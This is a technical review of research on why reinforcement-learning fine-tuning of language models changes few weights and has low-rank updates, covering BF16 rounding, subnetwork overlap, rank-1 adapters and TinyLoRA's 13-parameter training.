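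Both methods take the mask from a finished training run. But a lottery ticket works with all the other weights set to zero, so it shows that a network can be made smaller. The RL subnetwork would be useless without the billions of frozen pretrained weights around it, so the retraining experiment shows only that updating a small part of a pretrained network is enough to adjust it.

Mukherjee and colleagues stress that their masked runs recovered nearly the same weights as full training, whereas the goal of lottery ticket experiments is only to match its performance. The difference is real, but most of the agreement between the weights comes from those outside the mask, which match automatically.

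### Overlap between subnetworks

If RL always changed the same weights, the subnetwork might be a stable feature of the pretrained model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether it does by measuring what share of the weights that changed in one run also changed in a second run. If the two runs picked weights independently at random, the expected overlap would equal the share of all weights that changed in the second run.

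| What differed between the runs | Share of run 1's changed weights that also changed in run 2 | Expected by chance | Share of run 2's changed weights that also changed in run 1 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The overlap was always about 1.6 to 2.6 times what chance would produce, so the subnetwork is partly a property of the model. But it also depends on random differences between runs, since even when only the seed differed, about 40% of the weights that changed in one run stayed the same in the other.

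The overlap doesn't establish that the shared weights have a special role in the task. Anything that makes some weights more likely to register a change in every run would increase the overlap. Weight size is one such factor, because BF16 can record smaller changes in smaller weights.

These runs also show how much sparsity depends on the training settings. The two runs with different seeds used DPO from the same starting weights as the published Tülu 3 8B model, but left only 63.3% of the weights unchanged, compared with 81.4% in the published model. The two runs used batches of 32, while Mukherjee and colleagues used batches of 128 when they fine-tuned Tülu for the retraining experiment, so one pass through the same data would have taken them a quarter as many steps.

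### Training data close to the policy

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on in-distribution data, meaning data that resembles what the model would already write. They reason that learning from an answer requires little change if the model already gives it high probability. On-policy RL automatically uses in-distribution data, and DPO can too if the developer first runs SFT on the same data.

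They first ruled out two other plausible explanations for the unchanged weights, a KL penalty and gradient clipping. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with a GRPO variant, kept 69.8% of its weights unchanged with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it. Gradient clipping also had little effect in their tests, which is unsurprising under Adam.

The main evidence comes from crossing the type of training with the type of data:

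| Training | Data close to the policy | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own answers, after filtering out wrong ones | yes | 91.2% |
| RAFT++, which repeats the sampling, filtering and SFT | yes | 69.4% |
| SFT on outside data | no | 6.8% |
| DPO without earlier SFT on similar data (Zephyr 7B) | no | 7.7% |
| DPO after SFT (Tülu 3 8B) | yes | 81.4% |

SFT produced sparse updates when the model learned from its own correct answers, and DPO produced dense updates when the model learned from unfamiliar ones. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of algorithm does not determine whether updates are sparse. It agrees with the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which RL found solutions closer to the original policy than SFT did.

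The comparison is weaker evidence that the data is the cause, because the runs used different models and the paper doesn't match their learning rates or training lengths. The Zephyr figure is also uncertain, since the paper's text gives 6.8% and its table gives 7.7%.

One of the published models, Mistral ORPO beta, doesn't fit the explanation well. It was trained from a pretrained model with no SFT stage first, so by the paper's criterion its fixed dataset should have been out of distribution. Yet 76.9% of the weights stayed the same.

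### A possible mechanism

Zhang and colleagues later offered a mathematical account of how on-policy data could concentrate learning in a few weights. For weight $i$, let $h_i(x,y)$ be the rate at which the log-probability of answer $y$ changes as the weight changes. The weight's Fisher information $F_i$ is the average of $h_i^2$ over the model's own answers. The expected gradient is also an average over those answers,

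$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[a(x,y)\,h_i(x,y)\big]$$

where $a(x,y)$ depends on the training method. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product,

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

so a weight with low Fisher information has a small expected gradient unless $a$ is large.

In on-policy RL, $a$ is the reward minus its average for the prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a 50% success rate, $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}$ is 0.5. In SFT, $a$ is the outside source's probability for an answer divided by the model's, minus 1. If the source gives one answer a probability of 0.1 and the model gives it 0.001, $a$ is 99 for that answer, which alone raises $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}$ to about 3.1. The limit on the gradient is therefore about six times as high as in the RL example.

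Zhang and colleagues also explain why many weights have low Fisher information on text that the model writes itself. A weight affects the next token's probability only if it changes the scores of likely tokens by different amounts. If "tea" and "coffee" each have a probability of 50% after "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises both scores equally doesn't change either probability, so it contributes nothing to the Fisher information at that position. A weight that raises the score of "tea" by one unit and doesn't change the score of "coffee" contributes 0.25, the variance of the two effects.

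In the Qwen3 model, the largest gradients were concentrated in weights with high Fisher information, as the theory predicts. The 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with the 1% expected by chance.

But a small gradient doesn't imply a small update under Adam. The theory helps explain which weights receive the strongest signal from on-policy data, but not why most weights end up with exactly the same stored values.

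### The share of changed weights as a measure of pressure

Taken at face value, the finding suggests that RL applies much less pressure than SFT. A regulator could limit the share of weights that RL may change, and check compliance by comparing the model's weights before and after training. Mukherjee and colleagues also suggest that RL may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights. Someone worried about scheming might hope that RL preserves most of the model's motives for the same reason.

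Even if every measurement is correct, the share of changed weights is a poor basis for a limit. It levelled off near 20% in the PRIME run while training continued, so a cap of 25% would not have stopped that run. It also ranks runs oddly, since the share was only 14% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after thousands of RL steps, compared with 18.6% for a DPO stage of the Tülu 3 8B model and 31.5% for DeepSeekMath.

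A small share can also be a large number of weights. In a model with 7 billion weights, the 23% that changed in Eurus-2 would be about 1.6 billion. The percentage also doesn't show how far any of those weights moved or how much the model's output depends on them.

Developers could also deliberately reduce the share of weights that change. The random masks that Adewuyi and colleagues used keep at least 99% of the weights unchanged, with little or no loss of performance. If each trained weight moves 100 times as far as it would in full training, the Frobenius displacement is ten times as large, even though at most 1% of the weights change.

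## Why so few weights appear to change

Adam moves nearly every weight at nearly every step of an RL run, yet most weights in the finished model often match their starting values exactly. Much of this is due to the BF16 number format, which is too coarse to represent some small changes, so a weight can move during training without its stored value changing.

### Rounding in bfloat16

BF16 uses one of its 16 bits for the sign, eight for the power of two and seven for the remaining digits. This gives 128 equally spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. For a weight $w$ with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, the spacing is

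$$2^{e-7}$$

Near 0.02, the spacing is $2^{-13}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, so the next value after 0.02002 is 0.02014. If the optimizer adds $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the learning rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's main runs, to a weight of 0.02002, the result rounds back to 0.02002. The weight rounds up to 0.02014 only after it has moved half the spacing, which takes about 20 full-sized steps in the same direction.

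| Weight | BF16 spacing | Movement needed to register | Agreeing steps of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 0.001 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 10 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 20 |
| 1.5 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | about 1,300 |

The last row probably explains why normalization layers hardly changed in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined. The weights in these layers are often around 1, so a few hundred steps at this learning rate couldn't change them even if every step pushed in the same direction.

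### What a fixed tolerance adds

Movement goes undetected in large weights because of rounding, and in small weights because of the fixed tolerance used to compare them. Near $10^{-4}$, BF16 values are about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so a weight can move some 20 spacings and still be within a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. Zhu and colleagues therefore use a relative tolerance of 0.1%. Two different BF16 values always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so this test counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical.

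Under this test, Zhu and colleagues found that between 36% and 92% of the weights stayed the same in the RL models they examined, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in the SFT models. In DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the RL models, which was trained on mathematics with GRPO, 53.8% of the weights were unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the older threshold of $10^{-5}$ and reported 77.4% for the same model. For DeepCoder-1.5B, the two figures are 45.5% and 70.3%.

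The tolerance may not explain the whole difference. It matters only for weights smaller than about 0.002, and according to Miahi and Belilovsky's statistics, only about 6% of the weights in the related model Qwen2.5-1.5B are that small. If DeepScaleR's weights have a similar spread, the tolerance could explain about 6 of the 24 percentage points, and the two teams probably also differed in something else, such as which layers they counted. The Math-Shepherd figures from Mukherjee and colleagues, 80.8% and 52.5%, are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the tolerance used.

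### Changes at a single step

Miahi and Belilovsky measured sparsity between one optimizer step and the next. RL systems often train the model on one set of machines and generate its answers on another, so the trainer has to keep sending new weights. If few BF16 values change, the trainer can send only the changed ones. In a live run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes and reproduced the trainer's BF16 weights exactly.

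In five models from three families, about 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same at each step, on average. Almost all of these unchanged weights had non-zero gradients, since about 99% of all gradients were non-zero. A single full-sized step can usually change a weight's stored value only if the weight is smaller in magnitude than about 256 times the learning rate, or $7.7 \times 10^{-4}$ here. Between 2.4% and 5.2% of the weights in the five models are that small.

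Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that most of the changes disappear when the weights are converted from 32-bit format to BF16. They tracked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in five kinds of RL training and compared its weights in both formats before and after each transfer. More than 99% of the 32-bit values changed each time, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the BF16 values did.

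These figures are not directly comparable with the sparsity of a whole run. If a new random 1% of the weights changed at every step, less than 2% would remain unchanged after 400 steps. In practice, the same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth transfer in one of Hu and colleagues' runs, around three-quarters of the weights that changed had changed before.

### Why rounding at each step is not enough

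Developers usually keep two copies of the weights during training. The optimizer updates a master copy in 32-bit format, and the training software rounds that copy to BF16 each time the model runs. A step of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ may be too small to change the BF16 copy, but it remains in the master copy, where later steps can add to it. The BF16 value changes after about 20 such steps in the same direction.

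Rounding at each step can therefore explain why few weights change at any one step, but not, by itself, why so many are unchanged at the end of the run. Over 400 steps at this learning rate, a weight could move $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$, which is enough to change the BF16 value of any weight below 0.5. The weights that end up unchanged must have taken very small steps or steps that mostly cancelled.

Without a master copy, the small steps are lost for good, and rounding at each step does explain the sparsity of the whole run. Miahi and Belilovsky's main text describes training with 32-bit master copies, but an appendix calls the main results "pure BF16". In a separate run that did use master copies, more than 99.4% of the BF16 weights were unchanged at each step, so the per-step result holds with or without them.

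Noise alone would make many steps cancel. If Adam's gradients are pure noise, a typical weight ends up about $\sqrt{T}$ learning rates from its starting value after $T$ steps. The movement across many weights then follows a bell curve of that width, and the weights that moved less than half a BF16 spacing count as unchanged. This gives a rough estimate of sparsity for a run that learns nothing at all:

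| Run | Unchanged, weights near 0.01 | Unchanged, weights near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 steps at $10^{-6}$ | 87% | nearly 100% |
| 400 steps at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 39% | 69% |
| 10,000 steps at $10^{-6}$ | 24% | 46% |
| 3,100 steps at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 2% | 4% |

The first two rows resemble ordinary RL runs, and the last resembles an SFT run. The estimate uses only the learning rate, the number of steps and the rounding, yet it reproduces the broad contrast that Zhu and colleagues measured. High sparsity therefore doesn't require a special subnetwork or a reward signal.

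Mukherjee and colleagues found 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, far more than the estimate gives for a run of that length at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Either the learning rate was much lower than the estimate assumes, the weights were much larger, or the steps cancelled out more than independent noise would.

### Training in 32-bit format

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit weights to test the effect of the number format. The resulting models performed identically, but their updates were no longer sparse. The researchers concluded that BF16 had caused the earlier sparsity.

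Sparsity disappears almost automatically with 32-bit weights, since Hu and colleagues found that almost every one changes within one transfer interval. The equal performance is more informative, because the 32-bit run kept all the small changes that BF16 rounds away, and they neither helped nor hurt.

The BF16 figure is still accurate. If a developer releases a model in BF16, the unchanged weights have the same values as before training, even if they changed in between. But this doesn't show that training never updated them, or that they were irrelevant to the reward.

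### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues agree that sparsity is a surface effect, but they think rounding reveals a deeper pattern in where RL moves the weights. Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates.

The first reason is that on-policy training limits each step's KL divergence, which under certain assumptions also keeps the weight changes small.

The second reason is the geometry of the pretrained model. A matrix can be split into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The strongest few are its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that changing these would sharply disturb the model's behaviour, so a step limited to a small KL divergence goes mostly into other directions, where the loss surface is flatter.

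The third is precision. Where RL pushes a weight only weakly, the change is too small to register in BF16, so the stored value stays the same. On this account, a persistent bias toward certain regions of the model determines where the larger changes occur, and rounding makes the other regions look untouched.

Part of the mathematical support for the second gate is a standard result, Wedin's theorem. It limits the angle $\varphi$ by which an update $\Delta W$ can rotate the space spanned by the $k$ strongest patterns:

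$$\sin \varphi \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{\gamma_k}$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the $k$th singular value and the next. If the gap is 0.5 and the update has a spectral norm of 0.01, the rotation is at most about 1.1 degrees. The theorem explains why small updates preserve the principal directions. But it applies to any small update, including a random one or a short SFT run, so it doesn't explain why RL would avoid those directions.

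Zhu and colleagues found that the principal directions rotated much less in RL models than in SFT models. One of their comparisons used RL and SFT versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with similar mathematics scores, so a difference in skill at the task doesn't explain the result. RL might have rotated them less because it moved the weights a shorter distance overall, since a shorter update usually causes less rotation.

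### Where the changes fall

To test whether RL tends to change certain weights, Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard overlap, would be 0.5 if one run changed weights A, B and C and the other changed B, C and D.

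In the query matrix of one middle layer, the sets of weights that changed in different runs had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.43 if each set were random. Other matrices in the layer gave similar results. If every run changed the same share of weights, about 73% of the weights that changed in one run would also have changed in another, compared with 60% by chance. The changes also formed stripes along particular rows and columns, and in a separate run the stripes stayed in place as the number of changed weights grew.

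But rounding could produce much of this overlap even if training didn't favor particular weights, because every run from the same pretrained model starts with its small weights in the same positions. Suppose the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve around zero, pure noise moves them all by the same typical distance, and 60% of them change after rounding. Two independent runs would then have an expected Jaccard overlap of about 0.55. That would leave only the gap between 0.55 and 0.58 to explain, although such simple noise wouldn't necessarily produce stripes.

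In a second test, Zhu and colleagues examined "principal weights", the positions with the largest values when the matrix is rebuilt from only its strongest patterns. They use these weights as a stand-in for sensitive directions because disturbing them sharply reduced reasoning performance in earlier experiments. RL changed fewer of the principal weights, and more of the smallest weights, than chance would predict.

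Weight size also complicates this test, because principal weights tend to be large and a large weight must move further before its BF16 value changes. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the principal weights that were also small, the overlap with RL's changes fell further, but rounding would also produce that drop. A better control would compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, preferably in the 32-bit master copy.

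In the third test, the researchers rotated or shuffled the attention weights in two layers of a Qwen3 model before RL, in ways that left its outputs unchanged. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to the level expected by chance in those layers but stayed high in the others.

Zhu and colleagues consider the rotation experiment strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. It does show that the pattern of changes depends on how the pretrained model stores its function. However, a rotation also mixes large and small weights, so the small weights end up in new positions, and the changes that survive rounding should move with them. The researchers also shuffled the attention heads in one of the two layers, which would reduce position-by-position overlap even if training treated every head as before. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of sensitivity from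 the effect of weight size.

### Freezing the principal weights

If RL barely needs to change the principal weights, freezing them should do little harm. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, choosing the masks from the pretrained weights before any training. The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
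|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The order of the scores mostly fits the theory. Training only the principal weights gave the worst result and moved the policy away from its starting point more slowly than the other runs did. The mask that let all small or non-principal weights change came close to full training.

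The differences are small, though. That mask beat a random one of the same size by 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 points after 500. At 500 steps, nearly all of the advantage came from the 2024 AIME problems, where it scored 40.3 and the random mask scored 34.7. On the other three sets, the two masks were within 0.4 points. Training only the principal weights still reached 55.4, so RL can evidently use them when it can't change any others.

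### Does precision cause sparsity or amplify it?

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity to BF16. Zhu and colleagues argue that BF16 amplifies the sparsity but can't fully explain it, because their training software keeps the optimizer's running averages and the summed gradients in 32-bit format, which lets small gradients accumulate. They conclude that RL must consistently favour some regions over others.

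Something besides rounding has to keep the net movement of most weights small, but the argument's conclusion that it favours particular regions doesn't follow. A low learning rate with steps that largely cancel would keep the movement small without favouring any region. Miahi and Belilovsky take roughly this position. They say BF16 determines how large an update must be to change a stored weight, and RL's low learning rates keep most updates below that size.

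Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. The 32-bit experiment shows that whether a stored weight exactly equals its old value depends on the number format. How many weights fall below the threshold depends heavily on the learning rate, and Zhu and colleagues themselves found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised it. Their geometric account is about which weights change, and it may well be partly right about that. The stripes suggest some structure, and Zhang and colleagues found that the largest gradients on the model's own outputs are concentrated in weights with high Fisher information.

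Comparing how far the 32-bit master weights move could settle the question. If RL trains a distinct subnetwork, some weights should move much farther than others of the same size. If rounding explains most of the sparsity, the distances should form a single smooth distribution, with some falling below the BF16 threshold and others above it.

### How updates from separate runs compare

In model merging, a developer adds or averages the weight changes of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point, hoping to get the skills of both without further training. If each run changed only a few weights, the two sets of changes should rarely affect the same weights, which might make them easy to combine.

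Wu and colleagues found the reverse on grade-school mathematics problems. Every standard merging method they tried on two 7-billion-parameter RL models produced a model less accurate than the average of the two originals, while the same methods raised accuracy for two SFT models. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the SFT models started with lower accuracy and had more room to improve.

They also compared updates layer by layer within two pairs of RL models, one pair with 1.5 billion parameters per model and the other with 7 billion. In both pairs, the two models' updates were almost perpendicular in nearly every layer, with a cosine similarity close to zero.

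This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change many of the same weights while having no overall direction in common. For example, if one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, +1, +1) and another changes the same four by (+1, −1, +1, −1), the overlap is complete but the cosine similarity is zero.

Wu and colleagues think each RL run probably finds its own shortcut to solving the task, partly because of randomness in training. Noise in the updates would also give a similarity near zero. If two updates have the same useful component, of length 1, and each also contains independent noise of length 3, their cosine similarity is only 0.1.

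The failed merges are some evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation. If the two updates differed only by noise, averaging them would keep the shared component and shrink the noise, so the merged model should do about as well as the originals. The drop in accuracy suggests that the two runs made different useful changes that didn't combine well.

### What the sparsity figure responds to

The learning rate has the clearest effect. Miahi and Belilovsky raised it gradually from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps of each run. The share of unchanged weights began near 100%, fell to its lowest point around step 20, and partly recovered over the next 20 to 30 steps as Adam's running averages settled. In their experiments, rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ made RL unstable, so the rates at which RL works well also produce high sparsity.

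The number format can change the result by orders of magnitude for the same training. In one GRPO run, Hu and colleagues compared what each format would register between transfers:

| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing than BF16 | 2.4% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 0.07% |

The base model affects how many weights appear to change, because the gaps between BF16 values grow with the size of the weights and Adam's steps do not. If one model's weights are typically twice as large as another's, they need to move about twice as far before their BF16 values change. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, mathematics training with GRPO left 79.9% of the weights unchanged in a model that started from Qwen3-8B-Base and 68.3% in one that started from Qwen3-14B-Base. The runs may also have differed in their settings, so the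 difference can't be attributed to the base model alone.

Longer runs tend to change more weights. Among the RL models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, one trained for more than 3,000 steps left 38.4% of its weights unchanged, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% for three others trained only on mathematics or code. Wu and colleagues also found that sparsity fell gradually during PPO training of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, while accuracy went up and down. But in the PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked, sparsity levelled off near 80%. If the movement is mostly noise, its spread grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so sparsity can look almost flat over a short stretch late in a run.

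The choice between RL and SFT has a less reliable effect. Using the $10^{-5}$ threshold, Wu and colleagues found that one SFT run on mathematics left 60.4% of the weights unchanged, while an RL run from a different base model left only 46.5% unchanged. These two figures alone are not a reliable way to tell which model was trained with RL.

A developer could also get around a cap on the share of changed weights by lowering the learning rate and training for more steps. Halving the learning rate and taking four times as many steps leaves $\eta\sqrt{T}$ the same, so noise would change about the same share of weights. But the summed learning rate doubles, so a consistent push from the reward could move a weight twice as far.

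## The rank of an update and the number of parameters it needs

Counting changed weights ignores how the changes relate to one another. If training raises every weight in a matrix by the same amount, all the weights change, but a single number describes the whole update. Rank measures this kind of simplicity. RL updates have almost the highest rank possible, yet developers can get most of the improvement from updates of rank 1, and sometimes by training only 13 numbers.

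### Exact, stable and effective rank

Like a weight matrix, an update can be split into simple patterns, each with a singular value $\sigma_i$ for its strength:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input by moving the output in one direction $u_i$, and the strongest pattern comes first. The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero, and tiny changes can alter it:

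$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the left has rank 1, because its second row is twice its first. Raising one entry by 0.01 gives it rank 2, the maximum for a matrix of this size. The singular values are now about 5.008 and 0.002, so the matrix is still very close to a rank-1 matrix.

Two other measures give weak patterns less weight:

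$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If an update has five equally strong patterns and no others, both measures equal 5. For the noisy matrix above, the stable rank is 1.0000002 and the effective rank is 1.004.

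Noise has a larger effect in a big matrix. Suppose that training changes every weight in a 4,096×4,096 matrix by $+a$ or $-a$ in a rank-1 pattern, and adds independent noise with a typical size of $3a$. The pattern has a singular value of about $4{,}096a$, while the noise's largest singular value is only about $384a$, because the noise spreads over thousands of directions. The rank-1 pattern is therefore easy to distinguish from the noise, though it accounts for only a tenth of the squared Frobenius norm. The update's exact rank is 4,096, its effective rank is in the thousands, and its stable rank is about 10.

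### The rank that training produces

Mukherjee and colleagues reported that the updates to four models after RL or preference training had nearly full exact rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. The same updates were sparse, but a sparse update can have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal entries of a 4,096×4,096 matrix leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged and still gives an update of full rank.

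Ordinary training usually produces full-rank updates. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the rank-1 matrix $\delta x^{\top}$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ measures how the token's probability responds to the layer's output. A batch sums these matrices over thousands of tokens with different inputs, so its gradient can have full rank. Adam then rescales each entry separately, and rounding to BF16 adds small errors. Both usually raise the rank if it is not already full.

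*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for one token and takes it as support for the idea that a single pattern dominates RL updates. The support is weak because a sum of many different rank-1 matrices rarely has rank 1. SFT gradients have the same form, so the formula can't explain a difference between RL and SFT.

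The evidence on SFT is less direct. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL updates are approximately low-rank and SFT updates are not. If no low-rank matrix approximates an update well, its exact rank must be high, so SFT updates are full-rank too, and exact rank doesn't distinguish RL from SFT.

### What the strongest pattern can do alone

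Cai and colleagues reduced RL updates to rank 1 by keeping only the strongest pattern in each matrix. They scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the starting model. The resulting models reached 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning accuracy on average. The result also held outside mathematics, in a 4-billion-parameter model that learned a simple poker game by playing against itself. Against a fixed opponent, the model won 65% of games with the full update and 62% with the rank-1 version. SFT models needed many more patterns.

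The 99% figure is a ratio of accuracies, which makes the recovery look more complete than a ratio of improvements would. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the rank-1 version scores 79%, it recovers 98.75% of the final accuracy but 95% of the improvement.

According to Ye and colleagues, the strongest pattern is too weak to have much effect without scaling, because the other patterns account for almost all of the update's squared size. In the example with $3a$ of noise, scaling would make the pattern about three times as strong as it was after training. Cai and colleagues also found that several other strong patterns improved reasoning on their own. Their experiment therefore shows that one amplified pattern is enough, but it doesn't show that the others did nothing in the original model.

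Ye and colleagues argue that the weaker patterns are useful. In most of the models they tested, keeping only the strongest pattern and amplifying it lowered scores for safety, general knowledge and following instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B-R1, the score on a safety test fell from 77.4 to 73.2. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the model that R1 was trained from, scored 78.3. If the weaker patterns had only added safety, removing them should have returned the model to roughly that starting score. The drop below it suggests that amplifying the strongest pattern caused some of the damage.

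They also argue that the weaker patterns aren't random noise, because their singular values fall off smoothly and almost linearly. But the singular values of a purely random square matrix fall off in nearly the same way, so the shape of the decline doesn't rule out noise.

### Training with rank-1 adapters

A more direct test is to restrict the rank before training, as LoRA does. A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ for an $m \times n$ matrix has $(m+n)r$ trainable numbers instead of $mn$ (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, 2026). For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

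Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL on two sets of mathematics problems and found that rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. They chose a Llama model because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematical performance, which would make it harder to tell what RL had taught the model. Rank also made little difference in their longer experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, where the model's written reasoning grew longer with LoRA as it did with full fine-tuning.

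Rank mattered more in SFT. Low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but later fell behind, and the higher the rank, the more steps this took. Thinking Machines interpret this as the adapters running out of capacity.

### How TinyLoRA reaches 13 parameters

Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this with a method called TinyLoRA, which builds the update in four steps:

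1. Decompose each pretrained matrix $W$ and keep its two strongest patterns, written $U\Sigma V^{\top}$. These stay fixed.
2. Place a 2×2 matrix $R$ between them, so that the update is $U\Sigma R V^{\top}$. Changing $R$ recombines the two patterns, and the update has a rank of at most 2.
3. Replace $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random 2×2 matrices $P_i$, and train only the weights $v_i$:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big) V^{\top}$$

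4. Use the same $v_i$ for several matrices.

If $u$ is 1, the update to each matrix is a fixed pattern multiplied by one trainable number. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, so one number per matrix gives 196 trainable numbers. Sharing each number among about 15 matrices reduces the total to 13.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model scored 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. With SFT, it scored 83% and 84%. The researchers estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

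The paper's figures for the starting model are inconsistent. The text gives its accuracy before training as 76%, so training 13 parameters would add 15 points. The main results table gives 88.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 76.0% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The table covers separate runs on harder problems, and its scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models come from another paper, so different prompts might explain the gap. If 88.2% is the right baseline, RL with 13 parameters added only about 3 points on GSM8K, and the SFT models did worse than the untrained one. The abstract also describes the model that reached 91% as having 8 billion parameters, not 7 billion.

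The harder tests in the table don't depend on this baseline. The last column is calculated from the averages.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests | Share of full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 54.4 | 95% |
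| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 100% |

Training thirteen parameters with TinyLoRA gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. TinyLoRA changes the model only along the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. *The Path Not Taken* found that unrestricted RL mostly avoids these directions, but RL can evidently use them when it has no others.

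Morris and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model already has the knowledge to solve these problems, and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. Differences between models fit this explanation: larger models needed fewer trained parameters, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics, so tasks that require new knowledge may need far more trained parameters.

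### Intrinsic dimension

The idea that a large model can learn a task by adjusting very few numbers is older than TinyLoRA. Researchers measure this with the intrinsic dimension of a task. They train a short vector $z$ and use a fixed random matrix $P$ to turn it into a change in all the weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

The intrinsic dimension is the shortest length of $z$ that reaches a chosen share of full performance, often 90%. Applying a similar rule to the improvements in the table gives a figure between 196 and 392. This figure would be lower with a lower threshold, and probably different with another learning rate or kind of adapter.

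### How much information a reward carries

Thinking Machines expected low-rank RL to work because a pass/fail reward carries so little information. A policy-gradient update for one answer is $G = S \cdot A$, where $S$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability and $A$ is its advantage. Given the current model, $S$ doesn't depend on what the reward function favours, so anything the update reveals about the reward function $R$ has to come through $A$:

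$$I(G; R) \le H(A)$$

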